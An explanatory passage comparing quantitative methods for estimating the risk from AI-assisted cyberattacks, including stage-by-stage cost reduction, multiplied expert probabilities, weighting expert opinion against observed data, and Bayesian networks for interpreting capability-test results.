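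The Google DeepMind framework by Rodriguez and colleagues estimates the cost of an attack from what each stage costs without AI and how much a model reduces that cost. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, including $60,000 to develop an exploit and $10,000 to gather information about the target. A model that halves the cost of developing the exploit makes the attack 30% cheaper, while one that halves the cost of gathering information saves only 5%. In this example, a modest score on exploit development should worry defenders more than an excellent score on gathering information.

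This approach uses test results more directly, because an evaluator can divide the price of an attempt by the success rate to estimate the cost of a success. Defenders can also see which stage is becoming cheap. To get a probability of harm, someone would still have to estimate how many more people would attack if the price fell by 30%.

Murray and colleagues' method gives a probability that an attack succeeds by multiplying experts' estimates for each stage, but this magnifies differences between experts. Suppose one expert thinks attackers would get through each of five stages 40% of the time, and another thinks 60%. They might regard their views as similar, but their final answers are about 1% and 8%, which differ by a factor of more than seven. A single average would hide that difference, so reports should always include the range of answers with the result.

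### How much of the answer is opinion?

One objection to these methods is that the results depend mostly on expert judgement, so the formulas make them look more scientific than they are. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks is often unavailable and that experts disagree about how severe some threats are. Their inputs from industry may also be biased, because security companies can gain from exaggerating a threat.

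Their proposed method for combining opinion with data treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a certain number of observed cases, with a higher number for a more confident expert. If an expert puts a success rate at 30% with the weight of 200 cases, and 8 of 10 real attempts then succeed, the combined estimate is 68 out of 210, or 32%, which is barely above the expert's figure. With the weight of only 10 cases, it would be 11 out of 20, or 55%. An overconfident expert would therefore have too much influence unless someone checked the expert's record on earlier questions.

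The present system also depends mostly on judgement. OpenAI's staff decided which scores should count as warnings, and then whether success on a browser, an operating system and several benchmarks amounted to "many" hardened systems. A Bayesian network would still need such judgements, but the company would have to state them as separate numbers. An outsider who disagreed with one number could then change it and calculate how much the conclusion changes. Ecologists and maritime safety researchers have used Bayesian networks in this way for risks on which they have little data.

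This is a good reply to the objection that the methods are less objective than existing ratings, but it doesn't show that the methods give accurate answers. Jackson and colleagues want researchers to check whether a network would have predicted known incidents, such as the GTG-1002 campaign, from the information available beforehand. One or two correct predictions would prove little, and researchers who already know about an incident can easily build a network that fits it. Forecasts recorded in advance would be a better test, but collecting enough of them may take years.

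Until then, the methods are more useful for comparing options than for producing a final figure. In the invented network above, the estimate depends strongly on how often models that can't attack hardened systems still pass the test. Evaluators could investigate that rate by running the same models on easier and harder versions of a network, or with and without defenders. Even an accurate probability would not settle how much risk is intolerable. As Jackson and colleagues point out, that is a question for society, and the people who would suffer from an attack are usually not the ones who decide whether to release the model.
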